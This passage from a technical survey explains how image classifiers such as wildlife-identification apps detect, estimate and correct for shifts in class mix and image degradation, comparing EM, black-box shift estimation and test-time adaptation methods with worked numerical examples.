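| Context-aware test on the class probabilities | Only the chosen rate of false alarms, if the probabilities are accurate | Alarm if the photos look different | Alarm for the degradation, mainly in the common species |
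| Accuracy of each class, from true labels | No extra alarms | Alarm for classes with enough labels | Alarm, but misses species that the skew has made rare |
| CUSUM test for label shift | Alarm | Alarm if the probabilities move towards the expected new mix | Alarm, but late or by chance if the two effects cancel |
| Site accuracy, from a random labelled sample | Alarm if common species are hard enough to push accuracy below the limit | Alarm if accuracy falls below the limit | Alarm for the combined loss, which easy species can hide |
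| Average confidence | Estimate moves, but by the wrong amount unless confidence matches accuracy in every class | Estimate falls only as far as confidence does | Unreliable |
| Accuracy calculated from the estimated class mix | Correct estimate | Misses the lower per-class accuracies | At best includes only the effect of the skew |

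## Estimating the class mix and correcting predictions for it

Developers who know a site's class mix can also use it to improve the predicted labels. Suppose a photo looks equally like a red fox and a coyote, and coyotes outnumber foxes three to one at the site. The photo probably shows a coyote, but a classifier trained on equal numbers of both species doesn't account for this. Prior correction reweights the classifier's output probabilities to fit the site's class mix. It doesn't change the classifier's weights, so a phone can correct the prediction for every photo with very little computation.

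### Reweighting the probabilities

The method follows from Bayes' rule. Let ρ_k be the share of class k in the training data, π_k its share at the site, and P(x | k) how often photos like x occur within class k. An accurate classifier gives class k a probability p_k(x) proportional to ρ_k P(x | k). At the site, the right probability is proportional to π_k P(x | k). Label shift leaves P(x | k) unchanged, so the site's probability is proportional to (π_k/ρ_k) p_k(x). Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1:

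corrected p_k(x) = (π_k/ρ_k) p_k(x) / Σ_j (π_j/ρ_j) p_j(x).

The denominator is λ(x), the same quantity that the CUSUM test accumulates.

The photo in the softmax example had probabilities of 72% for red fox, 27% for coyote and 1% for snowshoe hare. Suppose the training shares were equal and the site has 20% foxes, 60% coyotes and 20% hares. The ratios π_k/ρ_k are then 0.6, 1.8 and 0.6, and multiplying the probabilities by them gives 0.43, 0.49 and 0.006. Dividing by their sum gives 47% for fox, 53% for coyote and 1% for hare, so the app now displays "coyote". Adding ln(π_k/ρ_k) to each logit has the same effect. SpeciesNet's country filter is an extreme version of this correction, with a share of zero for every species absent from the country.

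### An example with two bell curves

Suppose each photo is reduced to one number x. In each of two classes, x follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is −1 for the common class and +1 for the rare one. If the classes were equally common, the best rule would be to answer "rare" when x is above 0, which would be right for 84.1% of photos in each class.

At a site with a 20/80 mix, the classifier should predict "rare" only if 0.2 × P(x | rare) exceeds 0.8 × P(x | common). The ratio P(x | rare) / P(x | common) is e^(2x), so x has to be above ln(4)/2 ≈ 0.69. This means the classifier's original probability for the rare class has to be above 80%.

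| Share of the rare class | Site accuracy, uncorrected | Site accuracy, corrected | Rare class, corrected | Common class, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 30% | 84.1% | 86.1% | 71.8% | 92.3% |
| 20% | 84.1% | 88.8% | 62.1% | 95.5% |
| 10% | 84.1% | 93.0% | 46.1% | 98.2% |

At the 20/80 site, correction changes the labels of 13.5% of the photos. It fixes 9.1% and mislabels 4.4%, all of which show the rare class. An ecologist looking for that class would be worse off, because the classifier now misses 38% of it instead of 16%. Developers with such users can omit the correction. When the classes have equal shares of the training data, the uncorrected rule already gives the highest balanced accuracy.

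### Why random skew helps a corrected classifier

The site accuracy of any fixed rule is the average of its per-class accuracies weighted by the class mix, so it is a linear function of the mix. In the bell-curve example, each threshold on x gives one such line. Correction picks the rule whose line is highest at the site's mix, so the best achievable accuracy is the maximum of these lines. This maximum is convex, meaning that the best accuracy at the average of several mixes is never higher than the average of the best accuracies at those mixes.

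For example, a site with a 20/80 mix and one with an 80/20 mix average out to an even mix. The corrected classifier is 88.8% accurate at both sites and 84.1% accurate at an even mix. The frozen classifier is 84.1% accurate at every mix.

The same holds for any number of classes. When the class shares are random, a frozen classifier's expected accuracy equals its balanced accuracy, and a corrected classifier's expected accuracy is at least as high and usually higher. Hao and colleagues assigned shares at random, so correcting for each location's true class mix would have raised expected accuracy in their high-skew setting if the network's probabilities were accurate.

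Correction also cannot lower accuracy at any single site if the mix and the probabilities are right. In the two-species app, the frozen classifier was right on 66% of photos at the site where 80% show the hard species. Always naming the hard species would be right on 80%, so a corrected classifier must reach at least that. Even with correction, a skewed site such as a park with equal numbers of huskies and malamutes may be harder than an even mix of all classes.

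Correcting predictions for the wrong class mix can make them less accurate. In the bell-curve example, correcting for a 20/80 mix at a site whose mix is 80/20 lowers accuracy from 84.1% to 68.7%.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, mention a cautious alternative, the min-max criterion, which uses the rule that is best for the least favourable class mix. With two classes, this usually gives both the same accuracy, so skew no longer affects site accuracy. If one class is harder, however, accuracy at the even mix falls, as it did with the shifted threshold that evened out the errors on raccoons and kangaroos.

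### Estimating the mix by expectation-maximisation

Developers rarely know the class mix at a site, so they have to estimate it from unlabelled photos. Saerens and Decaestecker (2022), in *The old EM algorithm for quantification learning*, recall facing this problem when they classified the pixels of remote-sensing images by land cover. The shares of forest, farmland and city differ greatly from one image to the next.

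Their solution was expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for fitting a model when part of the data is missing. Here the missing part is the true classes. The procedure has three steps:

1. Take the training shares as the first estimate of the mix.
2. Correct the probabilities of every photo with the current estimate.
3. Average the corrected probabilities over all photos. The average for each class is its new estimated share. Return to step 2 until the estimates stop changing.

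In the bell-curve example where the rare class makes up 20% of the photos, the estimate starts at 50%. With many photos, it falls to 33.5%, 26.3%, 23.0% and 21.5%, and approaches 20%.

The final estimate is the mix that makes the observed photos most likely, so it maximises the sum of ln λ(x) over them. Saerens and colleagues warned that EM might stop at a local maximum. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar later proved in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) that this sum is concave, so every local maximum is also a global one.

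Twice the maximised sum can also be used to test whether the mix has changed. If it hasn't, this statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom for K classes. In an experiment by Saerens and colleagues with two classes and 1,000 cases per test set, the test flagged all 80 sets with a changed mix and none of the ten with the original mix.

### Inverting the confusion matrix

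Black box shift estimation estimates the true class shares π_k at a site using only the predicted labels from that site. Developers first use labelled test photos to measure the confusion matrix C, where C_kj is the share of class k photos that the classifier labels as class j. They then count the predictions at the site and solve the K equations that set the predicted share of each class j equal to Σ_k π_k C_kj.

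In the two-species app, the classifier answers "easy" for 90% of the easy species' photos and 40% of the hard one's. If half of a site's predictions are "easy", then

0.5 = 0.9π + 0.4(1 − π),

so π = 0.1/0.5 = 20%. Without this step, a developer who counted the labels would put the easy species' share at 50% and correct nothing.

In 2002, Saerens and colleagues described this calculation as the standard procedure, and epidemiologists had used a similar one in the 1960s. Lipton and colleagues extended it to modern networks and derived a bound on its error. The bound grows with the number of classes, the size of the shift and how much the classifier confuses classes with one another, and it shrinks with more photos.

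Confusion between classes magnifies errors in the estimated mix. For the two-species app, the calculation divides by 0.5, the difference between 90% and 40%, so it doubles any error in the predicted share. With 100 photos, the typical error is 5 points in the predicted share and 10 points in the estimate. OpenCLIP answers "laptop" for ImageNet's laptops and notebooks at rates that differ by only 0.19. At a site with only these two classes, an estimate based on the share of "laptop" labels would multiply errors by more than five.

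Small samples can give impossible estimates. If only three of ten predictions are "easy", the formula gives a share of −20%. At the site with the 20/80 mix, about one in six batches of ten would produce a negative estimate. Lipton and colleagues replace negative values with zero. When classes are too similar to separate, they suggest merging them, which loses their individual shares but keeps the other estimates usable.

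A different remedy is to pull the estimate towards the training mix. Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, choose the ratios w_k = π_k/ρ_k that minimise

mismatch with the predicted shares + c × (distance of the ratios from 1).

With a large c, the ratios stay near 1 and the labels hardly change. In tests on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, the method improved accuracy most when there were few images or the shift was large. The benchmark *RLSbench* (2023) uses it by default to estimate the class mix.

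### Calibration

EM relies on the probabilities themselves, so they need to be calibrated. For example, of the photos to which the classifier gives a 70% probability of raccoon, 70% should show raccoons. Neural networks are often overconfident.

Suppose the bell-curve classifier reports only whether x is above 0, and always claims to be 95% sure although it is right 84.1% of the time. At the 20/80 site, it answers "rare" for 29.5% of photos. EM then looks for a mix that fits the claimed accuracy:

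0.295 = 0.95π + 0.05(1 − π).

The result is 27%, not 20%. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu et al., 2020) analyses this case and shows that the error is proportional to both the gap between claimed and true accuracy and the size of the shift.

The confusion matrix avoids this error because it contains the measured accuracies, but it counts a photo with a 51% probability of raccoon the same as one with 99%. Garg and colleagues showed that black box estimation is roughly EM with this coarse calibration. When they ran EM on probabilities from the confusion matrix, its errors matched those of black box estimation. With finer calibration, EM's mean squared error was two to ten times lower.

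A common way to calibrate is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number chosen on held-out photos. Dividing the fox photo's logits of 4, 3 and 0 by 2 lowers the fox's probability from 72% to 57%. Alexandari and colleagues found that temperature scaling left the average probability of some classes too high or too low. Adding a separate constant to each class's logit, which they call bias correction, solved most of the problem.

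On CIFAR-10 with strong skew and 8,000 images, EM estimated the ratios π_k/ρ_k with a mean squared error of 0.0080 without calibration, 0.0069 with temperature scaling, and 0.0002 with both temperature scaling and bias correction. Black box estimation from uncalibrated probabilities had an error of 0.0009, so it was more accurate than EM except when EM used bias correction.

### Hundreds of classes and few photos

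The estimates are much harder to make when there are many classes. With 201 species and 50 test photos of each, developers have 10,050 labelled photos to estimate a confusion matrix with 40,401 entries.

The photos from the site are even scarcer. If the classifier labels every photo correctly, the squared errors of the estimated shares, summed over all species, average about 0.95/n after n photos. Assuming the even training mix instead gives a total of 0.042 at a location with Zipf parameter α = 1, so the estimate becomes better than that assumption after about 23 photos. If the classifier is 76% accurate and its errors fall evenly on the other species, this takes about 40 photos, and lookalike species increase the number further.

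A phone in the Nazar emulation would need almost three weeks to take 40 photos at two a day. All 16 phones at a location would need little more than a day, but pooling their photos assumes that their users photograph the same mix of species. Even with 40 photos, the estimates for rare species are poor, because a single photo is a share of 2.5%, five times the share each species would have if all were equally common.

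Experiments on CIFAR-100 suggest something similar. With 7,000 images and mild skew, well-calibrated EM had a mean squared error of 0.092 in the ratios, so its estimate for a class with a 1% share was typically off by 0.3 points. Counting a perfect classifier's predictions would give an error of about 0.12 points. A location in the emulation would take seven months to collect 7,000 photos.

### Measured gains

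Saerens and colleagues trained small neural networks on balanced data and tested them on skewed data. They used Ringnorm, an artificial dataset with two classes, and three medical datasets.

| Dataset | Share of the rarer class | Uncorrected accuracy | Corrected with EM | Corrected with the true mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ringnorm | 50% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| Ringnorm | 10% | 90.1% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
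| Diabetes | 20% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| Liver disorders | 20% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |
| Breast cancer | 20% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.6% |

The gains on diabetes and liver disorders were large, but even correction with the true class mix left accuracy below the 80% that always predicting the common class would give. This suggests that the networks, each trained on only 100 cases, gave inaccurate probabilities.

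Alexandari and colleagues tested EM with bias-corrected calibration on CIFAR-10, using random class mixes at three levels of skew. The mixes were equivalent to about 2, 5.5 and 9 equally common classes out of ten, and accuracy rose by 5.8, 2.1 and 0.8 points respectively. These results fit the convexity argument, since the mixes were random and the gains were larger under stronger skew.

On CIFAR-100, correction added 24 points under strong skew and 21 under mild skew. A mild skew can't explain a 21-point gain, so the correction probably also removed a bias in the network's predictions. In the diabetic retinopathy data, 73% of the original eye scans were healthy. Correction added 4.6 points when that share fell to 50% and 3.7 when it rose to 90%.

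*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) first makes a rough estimate of the class mix from images that the classifier is unlikely to have got wrong. It then updates the estimate one image at a time, using only the remaining images whose top label could change under a new mix. The method needs less strict calibration than earlier methods and estimated the mix better. But the paper concludes that current ways of adjusting classifiers to the estimated mix are ineffective and not robust, so a better estimate doesn't guarantee better labels.

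Correction can also lower accuracy when the class mix has not changed. *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) trained a classifier on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10 and tested it on ordered streams. Dividing by the training shares raised accuracy when the stream was close to uniform, but lowered it when the stream kept the training mix. Lipton and colleagues suggest correcting only after a test has found a likely shift. They also recommend balanced training data where developers have a choice, because a large gap between the training and site mixes makes the estimate less accurate.

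### Following a mix that changes

EM and black box estimation assume that the class mix is constant across the batch of photos they use. When the batch is a window of the most recent photos in a stream, a longer window reduces sampling error but makes the estimate less current, as Lipton and colleagues describe.

Suppose the hard species' share in the two-species app rises by one percentage point a day, and the app receives 32 photos a day from the location. Near the 20/80 mix, an estimate from the last two days lags by 1 point and has a sampling error of 12.5 points. With nine days of photos, the lag is 4.5 points and the error is 5.9. With 30 days, the lag is 15 points and the error is 3.2. The best window is about nine days, but it would be shorter if the share rose faster.

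Online EM avoids fixed windows. After each photo, it moves every share a small step towards the photo's corrected probability:

new π_k = (1 − s) × old π_k + s × corrected p_k(x).

With s = 0.02, a photo with a corrected probability of 90% for raccoon raises the estimated raccoon share from 10% to 11.6%. If a species' estimated share is exactly zero, no later photo can raise it, because correction multiplies the species' probability by zero.

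*Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) combines EM with a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible class mix is. It has a batch version and an online version for streams. A simple Dirichlet prior has the same effect as adding a few imaginary photos of each class to the real ones. With one imaginary photo for each of 201 species, a species missing from the first 40 real photos has an estimated share of 0.4% instead of zero. But the 201 imaginary photos also outweigh the 40 real ones, so the estimate depends heavily on the strength of the prior.

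Existing work covers streams less well than batches. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) notes that methods for label shift typically need a batch and don't handle a class mix that changes continuously. The 2026 paper on the incremental method also leaves streams to future work.

### Smaller models for skewed video

Some video systems have used skew to save computing time. Shen and colleagues ran a large network on at least the first 30 frames to find the dominant classes. They then retrained the last layers of a small network to recognise only those classes and "other". Frames labelled "other" went to the large network, along with 1% of the remaining frames to check for changes in the mix. Retraining took about 4 seconds for faces and 14 for objects.

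On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the small object network was 48.9% accurate and the large one 68.9%. When ten classes supplied 90% of the images, the combination averaged more than 84% accuracy, because the small network had far fewer classes to choose from. On faces in five clips from television and films, the system was 2.4 to 7.8 times as fast as the large network on a GPU and 2.6 to 11.2 times as fast on a CPU. Accuracy rose by 0.3 percentage points on one clip and fell by 0.4 to 4.0 points on the others. The system gained nothing when a class mix lasted less than about 20 seconds.

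Palleon, a mobile video system by Feng and colleagues, uses prior correction instead of retraining. It estimates the class mix by counting recent predicted labels, and compares windows of different lengths to detect sudden changes. It then multiplies each class's probability by that class's estimated share, unless the top probability is at least 90%. This exception lets it recognise a newly arrived class whose estimated share is still close to zero. For each mix, it also selects, from several networks, the one that uses the fewest resources while still being accurate enough.

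With a known mix of ten out of 1,000 classes, correction improved accuracy by about 25% on average, compared with about 2% for 900 classes. On four clips from television and films, where each scene had two to four people, correction improved a small network's accuracy by 6.2%. The whole system matched the full network's accuracy while running 5.4 times as fast on average and using about a fifth of the energy.

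Raw label counts worked in these tests, but they can be inaccurate when the classifier makes many errors. In the two-species app, they gave a share of 50% instead of 20%. The stream methods of 2025 and 2026 also adapt without retraining, and they account for such errors when estimating the mix. Retraining on a site's own images can lower balanced accuracy, as it did for Jeon and colleagues, and undoing it means restoring the old weights, whereas a phone can drop a prior correction as soon as the mix changes.

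## When the images degrade as well

Image degradation, such as fog or blur, changes the per-class accuracies a_k, which class skew alone leaves unchanged. A site can have both problems, and they need different remedies, so developers need to know how much of the lost accuracy comes from each.

### Splitting the loss

Write π_k and a_k for the class shares and per-class accuracies in the developers' test, and π'_k and a'_k for those at the new site. The change in overall accuracy is then

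Σ π'_k a'_k − Σ π_k a_k = Σ (π'_k − π_k) a_k + Σ π'_k (a'_k − a_k).

The first sum on the right is the mix part, the change that the new class mix would cause if the photos were as clear as in the test. The second is the within-class part, the change on each species weighted by how common that species is at the site.

In the two-species app, suppose heavy fog cuts accuracy from 90% to 80% on the easy species and from 60% to 30% on the hard one. At the site with the 20/80 mix, accuracy is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 40%, compared with 75% on the balanced test. In clear weather, accuracy at the site would have been 66%. The mix therefore accounts for 9 of the 35 lost points and the fog for 26.

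These figures depend on which change we count first. If the fog comes first, accuracy on an even mix falls by 20 points to 55%, and the new mix lowers it by another 15. Each change's share of the loss differs by 6 points between the two orders because the fog hurts one species more than the other. The formula by Prati and de Faria averages the two orders, which attributes 12 points to the mix and 23 to the fog.

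Developers need labelled photos from the site to calculate either part, because fog also biases the methods that estimate the class mix without labels. The foggy classifier labels 80% of the easy species' photos and 70% of the hard species' photos "easy", so 72% of its predictions are "easy". Black box shift estimation uses the clear-weather confusion matrix, so it estimates the easy share as (0.72 − 0.4)/0.5 = 64%, although the true share is 20%. The predicted accuracy is then 79%, almost twice the true figure. Prior correction based on this estimate would shift uncertain predictions towards the wrong species.

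### Which classes lose the most

Degradation can narrow or widen the accuracy gap between classes, depending on how it changes the features. The table shows the effect of two kinds of fog on the earlier bell-curve model of kangaroos and raccoons. Fog might make all animals look more alike, which moves both class centres towards the boundary. Or it might hide a raccoon's face mask but not a kangaroo's outline, which spreads out only the raccoon features.

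| Effect on the features | Kangaroo error | Raccoon error | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clear photos) | 7.9% | 24.0% | 16.1 |
| Both centres half as far from the boundary | 24.0% | 36.2% | 12.2 |
| Raccoon features twice as spread out | 7.9% | 36.2% | 28.3 |

Benz and colleagues studied adversarial perturbation, a related kind of degradation in which an attacker computes small pixel changes to make the network err. On CIFAR-10, cats were much more vulnerable to it than other classes. Training on such images, called adversarial training, widened the gaps between classes, but largely the same classes remained weak. They found similar patterns of class accuracy in a normally trained and an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and the cosine similarity between five adversarially trained networks was above 0.92 on ImageNet. This is only indirect evidence about weather, because an attacker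 looks for the worst change to each photo, while the effects of fog aren't chosen to cause errors.

To study weather and camera faults, researchers mostly use corrupted copies of standard test images. CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C each contain 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. In *Label Shift Adapter for Test-Time Adaptation under Covariate and Label Shifts*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on a skewed version of CIFAR-10, in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. They then froze the model and tested it on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity.

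The classifier's accuracy on corrupted images was 56.8% when the test set's class mix resembled the training mix, with a ratio of 50 to 1 between the most common and the rarest class. Accuracy was 44.7% with an even mix and 33.9% when the order of the classes was reversed. The weights and the types of corruption stayed the same, so the change in mix alone lowered accuracy by 23 points. Classes with few training images still had lower accuracy under corruption, even though the training loss compensated for unequal class sizes. Without the same figures for clean images, we can't tell whether corruption widened the gap between common and rare classes.

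### Benchmarks in which both change

WILDS, a collection of datasets with real-world shifts, includes a wildlife photo dataset whose test images come from cameras not used in training. The mix of species, the backgrounds and the lighting all vary between cameras, so a drop in overall accuracy reflects both the change in class mix and the change in accuracy within each class.

*RLSbench* varies the class mix separately from the images' appearance. It takes 14 datasets with natural changes in appearance, such as tissue scans from different hospitals or satellite images from different regions and years, and draws new class mixes for the deployment data, from mild to severe skew. This expands 56 pairs of training and deployment data to 560. It tests 13 popular domain adaptation methods, most of which train on labelled data from one place together with unlabelled data from another.

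When the class mix changed little, these methods often beat ordinary training on image data. Under the most severe skew, all of them except Noisy Student did worse than ordinary training. Two corrections solved much of the problem. One resamples the unlabelled images before each pass through the data so that the predicted classes are equally common. The other applies prior correction after training, using an estimated class mix. Together they often added 2 to 10 points of accuracy when the mix changed a lot, and changed accuracy by less than half a point when the mix stayed the same.

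Prior correction helped in the benchmark even though the estimate failed badly in the foggy example, perhaps because the changes in appearance were milder there than in the fog. Adaptation may also have offset some of the degradation first, since on images the adapted classifiers estimated the mix better than the unadapted one. Developers who face both problems should therefore probably deal with the degradation before they estimate the mix.

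### How entropy minimisation adapts a classifier

Test-time adaptation tries to repair the damage after release, using only the unlabelled photos that arrive. TENT, a well-known method, changes only the network's batch-normalisation layers. Such a layer rescales each channel, the output of one learned filter:

output = γ × (f − μ)/σ + β.

Here f is the channel's value, μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are two numbers that the network learned in training. A frozen classifier takes μ and σ from the training data. Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *NOTE*, explain that TENT recalculates them from the current batch of test images and then adjusts γ and β to lower the entropy of the predictions:

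entropy = −Σ p_k ln p_k.

Entropy is low when the classifier is sure of its answer. The photo that the classifier rated 72% fox, 27% coyote and 1% hare has an entropy of 0.64. If the fox logit were 7 instead of 4, the entropy would be 0.10.

Recalculating the mean can remove the effect of fog. Suppose a channel averages 2 on photos of the easy species and 4 on photos of the hard one, so its mean in training is 3. Subtracting that mean changes the averages to −1 and +1, and the classifier labels a photo "hard" when the value is above 0. Fog lowers every value by 1.

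| Photos | Mean subtracted | Easy species | Hard species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 3 (from training) | −1 | +1 |
| Foggy | 3 (from training) | −2 | 0 |
| Foggy, even batch | 2 (from the batch) | −1 | +1 |
| Foggy, 20/80 batch | 2.6 (from the batch) | −1.6 | +0.4 |
| Clear, 20/80 batch | 3.6 (from the batch) | −1.6 | +0.4 |

With an even batch, the new mean cancels the fog exactly. With the 20/80 batch, the species mix causes part of the correction, which leaves the hard species close to the boundary. On clear photos from the same site, the new mean only does harm. If every photo in the batch showed the hard species, their average would be 0 and the classifier would mislabel about half of them.

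*Adapt in the Wild* (2025) likewise reports that an uneven class mix biases the batch statistics towards some classes. Networks with group or layer normalisation, which don't average over other images in the batch, were more stable during adaptation. *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* (2025) also attributes poor results on mixed streams to batch normalisation, and instead divides the stream into groups and normalises each separately.

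### How predictions collapse

Minimising entropy causes a further problem, because a classifier can reach zero entropy by giving the same answer to every photo with complete certainty. Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, illustrate how skewed batches lead to this. If the first two batches contain only raccoons, each update makes the classifier surer about them by moving the decision boundary further from the raccoon photos. When kangaroos appear in the third batch, the boundary has already moved past them, so the classifier labels them as raccoons. Later updates make it surer of these wrong labels.

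How fast this happens depends on settings such as the learning rate. Boudiaf and colleagues tuned TENT for each of 12 test scenarios and then used the same settings in the other 11. In the worst case, accuracy was 66 points below the frozen classifier's. When they grouped images by class in another test, the classifier collapsed at two of three learning rates. The failed runs could not be identified from their entropy.

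An MSP drift detector could miss such a collapse as well, because the classifier's confidence stays high.

### One adapted model for each cause

Hao and colleagues use TENT in Nazar, but they adapt a separate copy of the model to each cause of drift, such as fog. The adaptation runs in the cloud because many phones are too weak for it. Ramanujam, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Remembrall*, found that retraining took up a median of 84% of the time when an existing video system ran on a small mobile GPU. After adaptation, Nazar's phones download only the new batch-normalisation layers, which for a ResNet-50 are 0.4 MB, compared with 92 MB for the whole network.

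To test the idea, Hao and colleagues split their animal photos into 17 equal parts, left one clean and applied a different kind of degradation to each of the others. The species were equally common.

| Adaptation | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 38.7% |
| One model for all photos | 42.4% |
| One model per cause | 61.5% |

A model adapted to fog was 66.7% accurate on foggy photos, but only 16.4% accurate on photos with other kinds of degradation and 26.8% on clean ones. Choosing the wrong model can therefore be worse than not adapting. The 61.5% is an upper limit in this respect, because the system was always given the type of degradation in the test.

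Nazar's advantage shrank when classes were skewed. In the emulation with seven locations and real weather records, Hao and colleagues set α to 1 and applied rain, snow and fog at moderate severity (level 3 of 5). Nazar did not beat the single adapted model, which they attribute to overfitting, because each adaptation used photos of a narrower range of animals. When they adapted the models four times over the 112 days instead of eight, each adaptation could use about twice as many photos, and Nazar was ahead by 0.9 points. Under more severe degradation, it was also ahead with eight adaptations. This makes sense, because more severe degradation increases the within-class part of the loss, which leaves more for adaptation to repair.

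Both systems had the same class mix in this comparison, so a favorable set of species would have helped both. Even so, the 0.9-point margin is small compared with the 19 points in the test with an even mix.

Nazar may also adapt to a location whose photos are all clear, because skew alone can pass the server's tests for a cause of drift. The last row of the fog example is such a case, where the new mean moved the hard species towards the boundary.

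### Adapting without trusting the batch

NOTE, the method by Gong and colleagues, makes two changes to protect adaptation from skewed batches. The first compares each photo's own average in a channel with the training mean and corrects the mean only if the difference is too large to be chance, so other photos in the batch have no influence. Suppose the training mean is 3 and the standard error is 0.1. With the default threshold of four standard errors, a photo that averages 3.3 keeps the mean of 3. A foggy photo that averages 2 differs by 1, which exceeds the threshold of 0.4 by 0.6, so the layer lowers the mean for that photo by 0.6, to 2.4.

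NOTE also keeps a memory of 64 photos for its updates. Once the memory is full, a photo with a less common predicted label replaces a random photo from the class with the most photos in memory. The memory therefore stays roughly balanced across classes even if a hundred raccoon photos arrive in a row, as long as the predicted labels are mostly right.

On CIFAR-10-C with images in a correlated order, where neighbouring images tend to share a class, NOTE had an error of 21.1%, 15.1 points lower than the best earlier method. On shuffled images, its error was 17.6%, about the same as the best alternative's 17.8%. Gong and colleagues put the new normalisation layers in before training, so the method is harder to add to a network that has already been trained.

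The best earlier method was LAME, by Boudiaf and colleagues, which corrects only the output probabilities, not the classifier's weights. For each batch, it finds probabilities that are close to the classifier's own but similar for photos with similar features. If nine photos look like raccoons and a tenth with nearly the same features gets a 51% probability of fox, LAME may change the tenth label to raccoon. It carries nothing over from one batch to the next, so errors can't build up. It also needs about half the time and memory of methods that update weights. But it can't repair features that fog has damaged.

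Some methods adapt the weights and also adjust the outputs for the class mix. The survey *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023) describes one such method, ROID, which bases a prior correction on the average prediction in the current batch. ROID smooths this average towards equal class shares, more strongly when the batch looks balanced.

Park and colleagues train a small extra network, the label shift adapter, before release. It takes a summary of the class mix and outputs changes to the classifier's final layer. They train it on three simulated mixes: the training mix, its reverse and an even mix. After release, the method estimates the current mix from a moving average of the predictions. The adapter adds about 1% to the size of a ResNet-18, and developers can combine it with TENT or with NOTE's normalisation layers.

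The table shows accuracy on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images. In the two skewed streams, the most common class has 50 times as many images as the rarest.

| Method | Mix like training | Even mix | Reversed mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen classifier | 56.8% | 44.7% | 33.9% |
| Batch statistics only | 78.6% | 53.2% | 25.2% |
| TENT | 80.4% | 43.7% | 20.3% |
| LAME | 58.3% | 41.6% | 31.5% |
| NOTE | 76.3% | 62.0% | 49.5% |
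| TENT with the adapter | 80.4% | 53.9% | 30.3% |
| NOTE's normalisation with the adapter | 80.6% | 63.3% | 71.6% |

TENT was 24 points more accurate than the frozen classifier on the class mix that resembled training, but 14 points less accurate on the reversed mix. A developer who tested it only on photos with the training mix would have missed this loss. With the adapter and NOTE's normalisation, accuracy was higher on the reversed mix than on the even one, because the adapter, like prior correction, can exploit a skewed mix.

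The adapter also did much better than prior correction. When Park and colleagues adjusted the logits with the estimated class mix and used the same normalisation, accuracy on the reversed stream was 39.7%, compared with 49.7% without the adjustment. The estimate came from the classifier's own predictions, which were still skewed towards the classes common in training. Given the true class mix, the adapter gained another 1.3 points on average.

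Park and colleagues tested seven methods without the adapter on a set that combined a reversed class mix with a change from computer-rendered training images to real photos. All seven did worse than the frozen classifier, which was right on 51.5% of the photos. TENT reached 48.7% without the adapter and 73.0% with it. All of these classifiers were trained on skewed data, so the adapter may help less in an app whose classifier was trained on balanced data.

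Researchers disagree about how sensitive NOTE's layers are to the width of the threshold. Park and colleagues found them highly sensitive, while Gong and colleagues used the same threshold in all their tests and found that the exact choice mattered little.

### Photos that arrive one at a time

A phone app usually receives photos one at a time. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared adaptation methods in this setting on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. The model was a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, which should make adaptation more stable. The images came either shuffled or grouped by class. The researchers either restored the original weights before each new type of corruption or never restored them.

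Several of the methods are designed to learn only from suitable images. EATA skips images with uncertain predictions and images that add little to earlier ones. SAR also skips unreliable images, some of which cause large, harmful updates, and it steers the model toward weights where small changes have little effect on the entropy. DeYO is a later method that also selects which images to learn from.

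| Method | Shuffled, weights restored | Blocks, weights restored | Shuffled, never restored | Blocks, never restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 24.1% | 24.9% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| EATA | 38.2% | 30.8% | 27.3% | 7.6% |
| SAR | 35.9% | 35.9% | 12.7% | 21.6% |
| DeYO | 42.9% | 43.2% | 12.5% | 12.4% |
| OriTTA | 49.6% | 49.0% | 40.8% | about 42% |

Averages over a few runs can hide collapses. Hwang and colleagues repeated the shuffled test on fog 100 times and counted a run as a collapse if accuracy fell below 5%. TENT collapsed in all 100 runs, DeYO in 66, and two newer methods, SaTeen and ReCAP, in 62 and 33. EATA and SAR never collapsed, but their average accuracies were 46% and 33%, compared with 59% for OriTTA, the researchers' own method.

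Before release, OriTTA uses the frozen final layer to calculate an ideal point in feature space for each class. During adaptation, it moves a photo's features towards the predicted class's point rather than minimising entropy. It does this only if the features are already fairly close to that point. It also stores one image per predicted class and regularly reclassifies the whole set. If more than a quarter of the stored images get the same label, it restores the original weights. This check works at a skewed site because the stored set has one image per class whatever the users photograph.

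The choice of network matters as much as the method. On a vision transformer with layer normalisation, OriTTA beat the best alternative on shuffled images by 0.6 points when the weights were restored and by 1.3 points when they were not. TENT still reached 48% without restoring the weights.

### Balancing the labels used for updates

Amar and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation*, added a correction to existing methods. The correction rescales the last 1,024 predictions until every class has about the same total probability. The model then learns partly from the rescaled probabilities.

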